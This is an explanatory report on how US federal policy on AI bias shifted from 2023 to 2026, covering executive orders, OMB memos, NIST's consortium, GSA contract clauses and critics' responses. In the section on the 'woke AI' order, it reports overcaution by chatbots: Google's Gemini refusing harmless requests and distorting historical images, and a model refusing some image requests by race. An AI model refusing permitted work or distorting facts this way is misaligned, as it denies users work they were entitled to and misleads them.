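# The US federal retreat from AI fairness and bias work in 2025

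## What the government did about AI bias before 2025, and what it withdrew

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help employers, lenders, landlords and US government agencies decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a home or a public benefit. These systems can work better for some groups of people than for others, and under President Joe Biden the federal government developed a set of policies for finding and reducing those differences. In 2025 the second administration of President Donald Trump withdrew the central parts of those policies and announced its own aim of ridding AI models of what it called ideological bias. Most of the policies of both administrations were executive orders, which are directives from the president to federal agencies, or guidance that agencies wrote to carry out those orders. So much could change within a few months because a later president can revoke an executive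 order with a signature.

### Two meanings of bias

Both administrations opposed bias in AI, but they used the word for different things.

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats or affects groups of people, for example by race, sex or age. Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen applications from 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is qualified. The tool passes 50 men and 30 women. That gap is a reason to examine the tool's mistakes, which are more informative than the pass rates. If 45 of the men and 27 of the women it passed were qualified, then it rejected 5 qualified men and 23 qualified women. Its decisions were right for 90% of the men but only 74% of the women. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the tool has no access to applicants' sex, because another detail, such as a career break, can act as a proxy.

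AI fairness is the research field that defines, measures and reduces such differences, and it covers much more than hiring tools. In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) described two studies she did with colleagues. One tested ChatGPT with ten varieties of English. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, an AI model that is trained on vast amounts of text and answers prompts in ordinary language. When users wrote in varieties other than standard American or British English, comprehension fell by 9% and demeaning content was 25% worse. The other study found that women appeared in 16% of image generators' pictures of financial analysts, although they make up 43.9% of financial analysts in the United States.

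Ideological bias is the Trump administration's term for political or social views built into a model's outputs. A clear example would be a chatbot that argued one party's side of every question about taxes. There are no pass rates to compare for this kind of bias, so somebody has to read the answers and judge whether they favor one side. The term hardly applies to a tool that only sorts job applications, because the tool expresses no opinions, though it can still be badly biased in the sense fairness researchers use. With chatbots and image generators, the two meanings can conflict. A developer who adjusts an image generator to draw more female analysts is reducing algorithmic bias, but a critic could say the adjustment builds a social view into the product.

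### Federal policy at the end of 2024

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, addressed algorithmic bias. One of its eight guiding principles was a commitment to equity and civil rights, under which Biden refused to tolerate AI that disadvantaged people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". The order also gave federal agencies specific tasks, most with deadlines. The Attorney General had 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices, and a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. The Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination in hiring with AI. The housing department had 180 days to explain how tenant screening software could break fair housing law. Two other departments had to address automated systems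 in public benefits, including whether people could appeal to a human being and whether the outcomes were equitable.

The order was less strict with regulators of private lending. Biden only encouraged the heads of two financial agencies to consider requiring the firms they oversee to check their lending models for disparities between groups.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops methods and standards for measuring AI, supplied a technical vocabulary for discussing bias. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the framework, including fairness "with harmful bias managed". It distinguishes bias that comes from institutions and society, from statistical problems such as an unrepresentative sample, and from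 how people think and interpret information. All three can arise without any intent to discriminate. The framework carries no penalties, so its effect depended on which organisations chose to adopt it or were told to.

Federal agencies' binding duties came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out presidential orders. Biden had instructed OMB to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, including reducing "disparate impacts". The term comes from the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful discrimination if it harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. OMB then issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10. It covered "rights-impacting" AI, roughly meaning systems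 whose output was a principal basis for a decision affecting someone's rights, and agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024.

An agency had to document any use of data about classes that federal law protects, such as race or age, and OMB advised it to check for proxies for those classes. It had to test whether the system's performance differed significantly across demographic groups in real-world conditions. It had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity, and stop using the system for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. After deployment, it had to keep monitoring for discrimination. It had to notify people adversely affected by a decision and, where practicable, offer them human review. They could also opt out in favour of a human where practicable, except in fraud detection or criminal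 investigations.

Several exceptions weakened these duties. They did not apply to the intelligence agencies. OMB could extend the deadline for a particular system by up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Trump took office seven weeks after the deadline, too soon for anyone to learn much about how well the duties worked.

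### The withdrawal, January to April 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the repeal did not address actions agencies had already taken under the order, so M-24-10 remained in place.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a phrase that shaped what followed, but did not define either expression. The order directed officials to review the policies made under Biden's order and draw up an AI action plan within 180 days, and directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit the new policy of American "AI dominance", as Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) recounts.

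OMB issued two memos on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, rescinded and replaced M-24-10. M-25-22 covered how they buy it. In presenting the memos, the White House (2025) spoke of bureaucracy and cost, and its federal technology office blamed slow AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

M-25-21 merged the older categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category called "high-impact" AI. The policy archive AGORA holds the full text as *Memo 25-21* (2025), and the table lists the memo's minimum practices beside those of 2024.

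| Subject | M-24-10 (2024), rights-impacting AI | M-25-21 (2025), high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes, in a real-world context | Yes, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Yes | Not among the minimum practices |
| Checking for proxies | Advised | Not among the minimum practices |
| Reducing disparities | Yes, including harmful bias and loss of equity | A description of planned measures against expected harms, such as unlawful discrimination |
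| Monitoring after deployment | Yes, specifically for discrimination | Yes, for adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil rights law |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Yes | Not among the minimum practices |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Yes, where practicable, with exceptions | Only for pilot programmes, when possible |
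| Public involvement | Consultation of affected communities, including underserved ones | An option for users and the public to send feedback |

Many requirements from the Biden guidance survived. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, a public inventory of their AI systems, an impact assessment for each high-impact use and a reviewer who took no part in building the system. The impact assessment has to cover civil rights, and when the data includes information about protected classes, the agency has to describe it. An agency that cannot properly reduce a system's risks must stop using it. The test for waivers is unchanged, and agencies still have to publish summaries of them. Brookings stressed this continuity in the title of its analysis, and the Federation of American Scientists found elements similar to the Biden guidance within a more flexible model that leaves more decisions to each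 agency.

That reading is right about administrative structure but too generous about algorithmic bias, because M-25-21 dropped the duty to measure it. Under M-24-10, an agency using the screening tool described earlier would have had to compare its accuracy for men and women, and would have found that it was right for 90% of men and 74% of women. Under M-25-21, the agency could test the tool on all 200 applicants together, record that it was right 82% of the time, and meet the testing requirement. The agency would still have to plan for any unlawful discrimination it anticipated, but it would have little reason to anticipate any if it never split its results by group. Applicants who never learned that software had rejected them would also find it hard to appeal.

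OMB also gave agencies 365 days to document that they followed the new practices, which moved the deadline from December 2024 to April 2026.

The advice on buying AI changed in a similar way. In 2024 OMB had encouraged agencies to ask sellers of generative AI for test results on discriminatory outputs, and to check biometric systems such as face recognition for unwanted bias. The corresponding advice in M-25-21 concerns data rights, performance and competition among suppliers. M-25-22 did keep one way to raise civil rights concerns. It requires agencies to include privacy and civil liberties staff in the teams that plan purchases, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*.

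None of this changed the anti-discrimination statutes, which only Congress can amend, although a separate April 2025 order directed agencies to pull back from enforcing disparate-impact liability. The April memos did not replace the withdrawn tests with rules about ideological bias, which came in a July 2025 order on the language models that agencies buy.

### The consortium agreement at NIST

The new meaning of bias appeared sooner at NIST. The agency works on AI measurement with a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations, which was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had revised the cooperative research agreement that members sign. The revised agreement reportedly no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members, and it asked them to reduce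 ideological bias. Public knowledge of this revision comes from press reporting.

Accounts differ on how far NIST went. Smith, who credits WIRED, wrote that NIST had taken the three terms off a list of expected skills and told its partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes a much stronger step, in which NIST sent out the new agreement in early March and instructed scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. According to the same article, the earlier agreement had strongly encouraged technical work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic inequality.

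Official texts allow a partial check. When NIST founded the consortium, it listed the areas of expertise it wanted in a Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). NIST's application page, as of October 2026, has a list in the same format. The page now says "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" because Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to change their terminology. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the change left legal definitions as they were for the time being. The table treats the two terms as the same.

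| Expertise sought in November 2023 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data and data documentation | Kept |
| AI metrology (the science of measurement) | Kept |
| AI governance | Kept |
| AI safety | Gone |
| Trustworthy AI | Gone |
| Responsible AI | Gone |
| AI system design and development | Kept |
| AI system deployment | Kept |
| AI red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) | Gone |
| Human-AI teaming and interaction | Gone |
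| Test, evaluation, validation and verification methodologies | Kept |
| Socio-technical methodologies | Gone |
| AI fairness | Gone |
| AI explainability and interpretability | Kept |
| Workforce skills | Kept |
| Psychometrics | Kept |
| Economic analysis | Kept |
| (no entry) | Security vulnerabilities, new |

All three terms in the press accounts are missing from the later list, which supports the milder version of the story. But NIST created the page only in December 2025, so the comparison cannot show that they were removed in March. It also provides no evidence about the request to reduce ideological bias, because that phrase does not appear on the page.

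It does show that NIST cut more widely than the reports suggested. NIST dropped four further areas, including socio-technical methods, which study AI together with the people and institutions around it and would naturally include work on discrimination. It also dropped red teaming, although the new entry on security vulnerabilities may cover some of the same work. The purpose of the measurements NIST sought changed from promoting the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" in 2023 to promoting development of the technology in 2026.

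### Later changes at NIST

In June 2025 the administration changed the name of NIST's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates the most advanced models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later the White House published the action plan that Order 14179 had called for. *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

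It is hard to predict how much of the framework's treatment of bias such a revision would remove. Harmful bias is not on the White House's list, and the passage that mentions DEI by name is about the make-up of the workforce that manages AI risks. An editor could delete that passage and leave fairness among the seven characteristics, or could treat the whole subject of group disparities as DEI. No revised framework appears to have come out by early December 2026. NIST has kept publishing in other areas, and in November it released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them (NIST, 2026).

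The consortium had gone quiet before 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, invited new members and announced a wider scope that included promoting American AI technology. In its formal notice, NIST (2026) based the change on Order 14179, the action plan and a 2020 statute on AI research, and said that existing members might have to sign amended agreements. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. It is therefore difficult to say what the consortium had achieved by then, and outsiders cannot tell how much fairness research was under way when "fairness" was removed from the list.

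Six task groups now do the work. They cover draft standards for testing AI, tools for assessing its risks and impacts, gaps in the science of evaluation, templates for documenting data and models, chemical and biological security, and the limitations of generative AI. The last group's stated subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack, although its title, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", looks like a holdover from the older programme. NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Its list of subjects omits differences between demographic groups and political slant, and begins with misinformation, which the White House wanted out of the risk framework. The group on risks and impacts could take up discrimination,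 but NIST's description does not mention it.

NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August 2026. Outsiders are unlikely to hear much about it from the members. Under the amended agreement, members may describe the consortium publicly only in one prescribed statement and may repost news about it only if NIST was the original source, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. They must also send NIST drafts of any opinion articles for clearance.

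## The administration's case and its rules for buying AI models

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set rules against ideological bias in the large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies buy. "Woke" is a mostly hostile term for progressive views on race, sex and gender.

### The argument for the order

The administration argues that Americans need accurate answers from AI because they will use it to learn and to find information. A developer can train a model to give answers that serve a social goal, and users then get those answers even when they are untrue, often without knowing that anyone made that choice. Trump singled out DEI as an ideology that "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes".

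The second part of the argument concerns the government's role as a customer. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but that it is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Companies may still sell such models to other customers. People who aren't conservative can accept this reasoning too. Someone who wants image generators to show more women at work can also think that pictures of the Founding Fathers should be historically accurate, and that taxpayers should not fund a product that deliberately gets this wrong.

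The White House gave three examples in the order, without naming the models or their developers. One model changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone (refer to them as the wrong gender), even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

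The pictures of historical figures match a well-known failure of Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at the company, explained the error in a blog post. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want variety, but it had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan also admitted that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests. He called the images embarrassing and wrong.

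Raghavan's account supports much of the administration's case. Google made an adjustment for the sake of representation, which produced false pictures that users had not asked for. But his account does not support the order's claim that the developer had trained the model to put DEI ahead of accuracy, because he described a mistake in applying the adjustment, not a decision about which goal mattered more. The refusal to celebrate white people's achievements resembles the excessive caution he described. The nuclear example is a different kind of failure, since whether to misgender someone to prevent a catastrophe is a moral question, and the model's answer can be absurd without getting any fact wrong.

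Besides false history, the order's account of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Tuning an image generator to draw more female financial analysts would plausibly count as manipulating representation, even if the change made the pictures reflect the real workforce more accurately. Discrimination by race or sex overlaps with algorithmic bias, but Trump did not direct anyone to measure how models treat different groups.

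Some conservatives outside the White House were already scrutinising the government's own work on bias. On 7 March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organisation, filed a Freedom of Information Act request with NIST. It asked for all documents from NIST's AI Safety Institute, including messages with members of its consortium, that contained terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". The request covered the period from January 2023 to the day Trump returned to office. It also included any paragraph that mentioned both "bias" and "AI", which would cover routine discussion of statistical error.

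Alliance Defending Freedom justified its records request by citing the public interest in "the government's regulation of private AI models". It also cited a 2024 House of Representatives committee report whose title accused the federal government of trying to control AI to suppress free speech. On this view, an agency that helps companies reduce harmful bias also influences their products' output. The group was seeking evidence, however, and offered none in the request. "Regulation" is also a strong word for NIST's work, since its risk framework is voluntary.

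### How the order works

Trump told agencies to buy only LLMs built in line with two Unbiased AI Principles. Under the "truth-seeking" principle, a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the "ideological neutrality" principle, a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

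That last exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. Trump instructed OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A vendor that uses a system prompt to make a chatbot favour one party's tax policy breaches the principle if it hides the instruction, but has a good argument that it complies if it shows the instruction to the people who use the chatbot. The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further, since a model can pick up a political slant from its training text without any developer intending it.

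Supporters can argue that the government is not dictating opinions to AI companies, because a vendor may keep its opinions if it discloses them. This argument is weaker for the truth-seeking principle. Trump offered the disclosure option only for neutrality, so a vendor cannot settle a complaint about false answers by publishing its system prompt.

Agencies enforce the principles through their contracts. Every LLM contract signed after OMB issued its guidance must require compliance, and agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service. That cost could be large and unpredictable if the agency has connected the model to many of its systems.

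Trump also required OMB's guidance to account for what is technically possible, leave vendors room to take different approaches, and, where practicable, avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). The guidance had to make suitable exceptions for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence and military operations.

Two of the order's three examples concern pictures, but its principles are binding only for purchases of LLMs, which it defines as models that produce natural-language responses. Trump left it to OMB to list the factors agencies should weigh when deciding whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

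### What OMB asked vendors to disclose

The guidance was due within 120 days, but OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued it three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually called M-26-04, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a way for their staff to report outputs that violate the principles. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

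An agency buying an LLM must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the scores on standard tests
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles

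These requirements are easy to meet. Large AI developers commonly publish the documents already, and Vought wrote that a general inbox could be enough for collecting feedback. None of the four items is a test of political slant.

Agencies may ask for more information if they think a particular use needs it, and Vought suggested that public-facing models might. The optional list includes system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, any training done abroad, any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of the vendor's own "bias evaluations". The memo does not define that term, so a vendor could presumably submit tests of how its model treats men and women, but Vought's only example is a political test that uses prompt pairs. The evaluator makes the same request for two political sides, such as a speech for each party's candidate, and compares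 the answers.

Vought told agencies to make the disclosure requirements material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. This gives an agency a stronger legal basis for ending a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. He also accepted that the importance of each principle varies by setting, and expected truth-seeking to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

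The memo excludes national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also excludes AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. For image and voice generators, agencies should use the guidance to shape their documentation requirements where practicable, which partly covers the order's opening example.

Vought also changed the wording of the neutrality principle, shortening Trump's "ideological dogmas such as DEI" to "ideological dogmas". The memo does not mention DEI anywhere. Without the example, the principle reads as a rule against slant from any direction, and a vendor would find it harder to argue that it covers only progressive views. The change has little legal weight, because OMB cannot amend an executive order and agencies still have to follow the original.

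### The GSA clause, from March to October 2026

Most vendors encounter these rules in the standard contract terms of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA wrote two drafts of a clause for AI contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001, before settling on a final version. Most of the clause concerns who owns and protects government data, and only a small part deals with bias.

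GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, five days before the agencies' deadline. Contractors would have had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that an AI system followed both principles. The draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which OMB had avoided doing. It was also stricter than the order, because it kept the ban on intentionally building ideological judgments into a model but left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. Read literally, this removed the disclosure option that Trump had told OMB to provide.

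GSA also reserved the right to run automated tests on a contractor's system at any time, using its own benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It could test for bias, untruthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". GSA would not have to reveal the questions or methods, so a contractor that failed could not check the result.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, compared it with the March text in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA had softened many of the terms that industry disliked, such as a flat ban on foreign AI components. Pullin and colleagues found the new draft stricter only in its terms on unbiased AI. GSA removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors would have to "ensure" compliance. It dropped the reference to DEI but added a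 list of ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, later fine-tuning and system prompts. Contractors gained some protection, because GSA would have to reveal its benchmarks if it took action against them over bias, and each contract would cap decommissioning costs.

Many contractors find it hard to accept an unqualified duty to "ensure" neutrality because they often resell or build on a model that another company trained. They cannot retrain the model and may know little about how its developer trained it. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised objections over the summer, and that the principles were one of the main subjects of dispute.

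GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an LLM or a similar product in which the language model is a material feature. It does not apply when a contractor uses an LLM only in its internal systems. Formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

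| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's main duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Ensure that the LLM follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual answers that prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideological dogma | Banned, with DEI as the example | Banned, with no example but a list of methods | The list of principles is gone, as is the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments |
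| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks that GSA may keep secret | At any time, but GSA must reveal benchmarks if it acts against a contractor over bias | Kept, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspending use of the model | Until the contractor resolves the problem | Until the contractor resolves the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays up to a cap set in each contract | Contractor pays up to 25% of the value of the affected order |

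*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives the final wording. It obliges contractors to follow mostly the truth-seeking half of the principles, and it drops the word "historical" before "accuracy", which had recalled the Gemini pictures. Neutrality remains mainly in the government's right to test. A contractor whose model produces ideological content may not have broken any specific promise, but the government can still stop using the model. The word "unsolicited" seems to preserve the order's distinction between opinions that a user asks for and opinions that a model gives without being asked.

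Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA removed the list that explained them, as Will (2026) noted in *‘Hallelujah’*. Trump's order still requires each agency to include compliance with both principles in its LLM contracts. An agency that relies only on the GSA clause may therefore fail to comply with the order, so adding its own terms would be safest.

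### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

The Energy Department already had its own terms, which it sent to its contracting officers on 8 May 2026, eight weeks after OMB's deadline. Its letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), borrows OMB's title. The attached contract clause defines neutrality without mentioning DEI. By default, a system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint, but it may argue for one if a user asks. This is a firmer commitment to neutrality than anything quoted from GSA's final clause.

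The clause also brings back the older meaning of bias. Contractors must run and document evaluations for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and give the government summaries on request. They must also check each year that the system still complies and keep records of their "bias and fairness testing". The Department of Energy separately defines algorithmic bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes, and links it to the government's obligation to serve all citizens equitably. If the department bought the hiring tool in the earlier example, the vendor would have to look for the gap in accuracy between men and women.

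The order against "woke AI" therefore led at least one department to write a duty to test for demographic bias into some contracts. The letter applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase, and it excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the national laboratories. The department found the policy too complex to apply to research for now and promised further guidance. The clause allows the department to withhold payment or end a contract over uncorrected violations, but does not mention the decommissioning costs that Trump told agencies to charge.

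The Pentagon's guidance came on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders a memo with three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials who need an LLM use the first to choose which disclosures to request, the second lists instructions for vendors on the documents they must submit, and the third provides contract language. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, but he let each part of the military adapt the wording to the purchase and its level of risk. Two Pentagon offices buying the same model could therefore ask its vendor for quite different evidence of neutrality.

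## The case made by AI ethics researchers and civil rights groups

Fairness researchers began objecting in March 2025, while the administration was still withdrawing Biden's policies on algorithmic bias. After the July order, civil liberties and civil rights groups also challenged the new rules against ideological bias, which they considered vague and open to political abuse.

### Algorithmic bias as a scientific finding

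Over 200 researchers stated in an open letter of 21 March 2025, *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, that scientists agree AI can worsen discrimination, and that biased systems can violate civil rights even when their developers and users mean well. The signatories included Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose research had found that facial recognition worked significantly worse for Black people and women, especially Black women.

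The signatories also pointed out that Republicans had shared this concern. In 2020 the first Trump administration made fairness and non-discrimination a principle for regulating AI, and Trump signed an order telling the government to use AI in ways that protect civil rights. As recently as 2024, a bipartisan House task force listed harmful bias among the major risks of badly designed AI.

Smith, another signatory, argued that fairness research deals with two practical defects. Some models work less well for certain people, which matters if someone needs a chatbot to get a public benefit and it struggles with their variety of English. Models also exaggerate stereotypes. In her study of image generators, the pictures almost always overstated the share of men in mostly male occupations. Researchers can measure both defects, so Smith considers it a political act to call their work ideological.

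Her case is stronger on the first defect, since hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that misunderstands its users. The second involves a choice about what the pictures are for. How often women appear in them can be measured, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an image generator should match the workforce. The open letter's signatories left room for that disagreement by agreeing that bias is a problem and describing the solutions as a matter of continuing research.

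Several researchers also argued that bias makes AI products harder to sell. Hendrix (2025) interviewed three of the signatories in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that people will not want to use speech recognition that fails on a Texan accent, or medical software that underestimates the risks to Black patients. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, warned that American companies will lose customers abroad if a foreign rival's product handles Indian accents better.

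In the Associated Press article *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk described how Google's image tools got better at portraying the range of human skin tones after the company adopted a colour scale he invented. It replaced an older scale designed for doctors treating white dermatology patients. Monk said that consumers responded very positively. Dozens of products already use his scale, and he does not expect companies to drop it. He called Google's wish to sell worldwide "kind of DEI-immune", but he worries that companies will spend less on similar projects in future.

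Monk's example also suggests a limit to the commercial argument. Companies have reason to fix a camera that disappoints its buyers, but less reason to fix software that wrongly rejects claims for public benefits, because the agency buys the software and the claimants have no say. The withdrawn federal tests covered this kind of system.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, gave the administration's view in April 2025 when he accused Biden of using AI policy for "promoting social divisions and redistribution in the name of equity". Someone could share this objection to what the government did about group differences and still want agencies to measure them. When AP asked the administration for examples, it included among its examples a sentence from a Biden-era research strategy warning that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes".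 That sentence is mainly a claim about what AI can do and proposes no redistribution. Citing it supports the researchers' complaint that the administration treats the finding itself as ideology.

The researchers regard ideological bias as part of their subject. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that identifying the viewpoints an LLM favours is a fascinating technical problem, but that nobody can study it without being allowed to talk about bias. Pierson cited bias against conservatives as a reason the subject is "not just like a leftist thing". Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's term, told AP that anyone who worries about ideologically biased AI has recognised the problem of algorithmic bias. Her argument blurs a difference, because a chatbot can favour one party without working worse for any group of users. She is right that the two problems call for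 some of the same skills, such as comparing a model's answers to matched prompts. But she thought the two sides were unlikely to work together.

### A neutrality rule that names one ideology

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are non-profit digital rights groups. In joint comments on GSA's first draft clause, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) argued that the Unbiased AI Principles contradict themselves. The draft required neutral tools but also named viewpoints that the government disfavours, and the groups argued that no company could satisfy both parts.

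Others made similar complaints when Trump signed the order. Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s Order Against Woke AI Will Create Real Harm* says the policy redefines neutrality "through a political lens". In TechCrunch's *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order could reshape how US tech companies train their models*, Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist and former US science envoy for AI, said the administration throws anything it dislikes onto a "pejorative pile of woke". The order's origins give critics some support. According to AP's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he sent them to Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist known for fighting DEI programmes.

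Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, disagreed. He told AP that the order's introduction was "rhetorically pointed" but that companies should find its instructions easy to follow. He said the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" because a developer may keep one and disclose it, which he called "pretty light touch".

Chilson reads the order correctly, and the contradiction is less complete than the four groups claimed. A rule against all political dogmas can name one as an example and still apply to the rest. But purchasing officials learn from the example what to look for, and they may never check for a slant in the other direction. GSA's first draft also left out the disclosure exception that Chilson's defence depends on.

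Six civil rights and public interest organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) that GSA did not define diversity, equity and inclusion, a phrase that commonly covers many lawful practices and some that civil rights law requires. For instance, a company may need to examine how its model handles race to show that the model does not discriminate. The groups also found the dictionary definitions of "ideological" and "partisan" broad enough to cover the president's "America First" platform, free speech and equality before the law.

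Since OMB and GSA both dropped the reference to DEI, the charge of contradiction applies mainly to Trump's order, which still names it.

### Federal contracts as political leverage

Critics feared that officials would use their power to interpret the vague rule to change how companies build their models. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under Biden, told AP that the administration was taking a "softer but still coercive route" than China, where the state approves AI models before release and makes companies filter out banned subjects. He predicted that American companies would censor themselves to keep receiving government money. Chilson rejected the comparison because the order does not require or ban specific outputs.

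CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC applied Secreto's argument to the contract terms. They noted that GSA's draft relied on ideas such as "objectivity" without explaining what those ideas would mean in practice. *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), a summary of the draft on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, points out that a company could lose its contract if it failed the government's undisclosed tests for those qualities. The four groups expected some companies to remove safeguards to satisfy the government, and more responsible ones to stop working with it.

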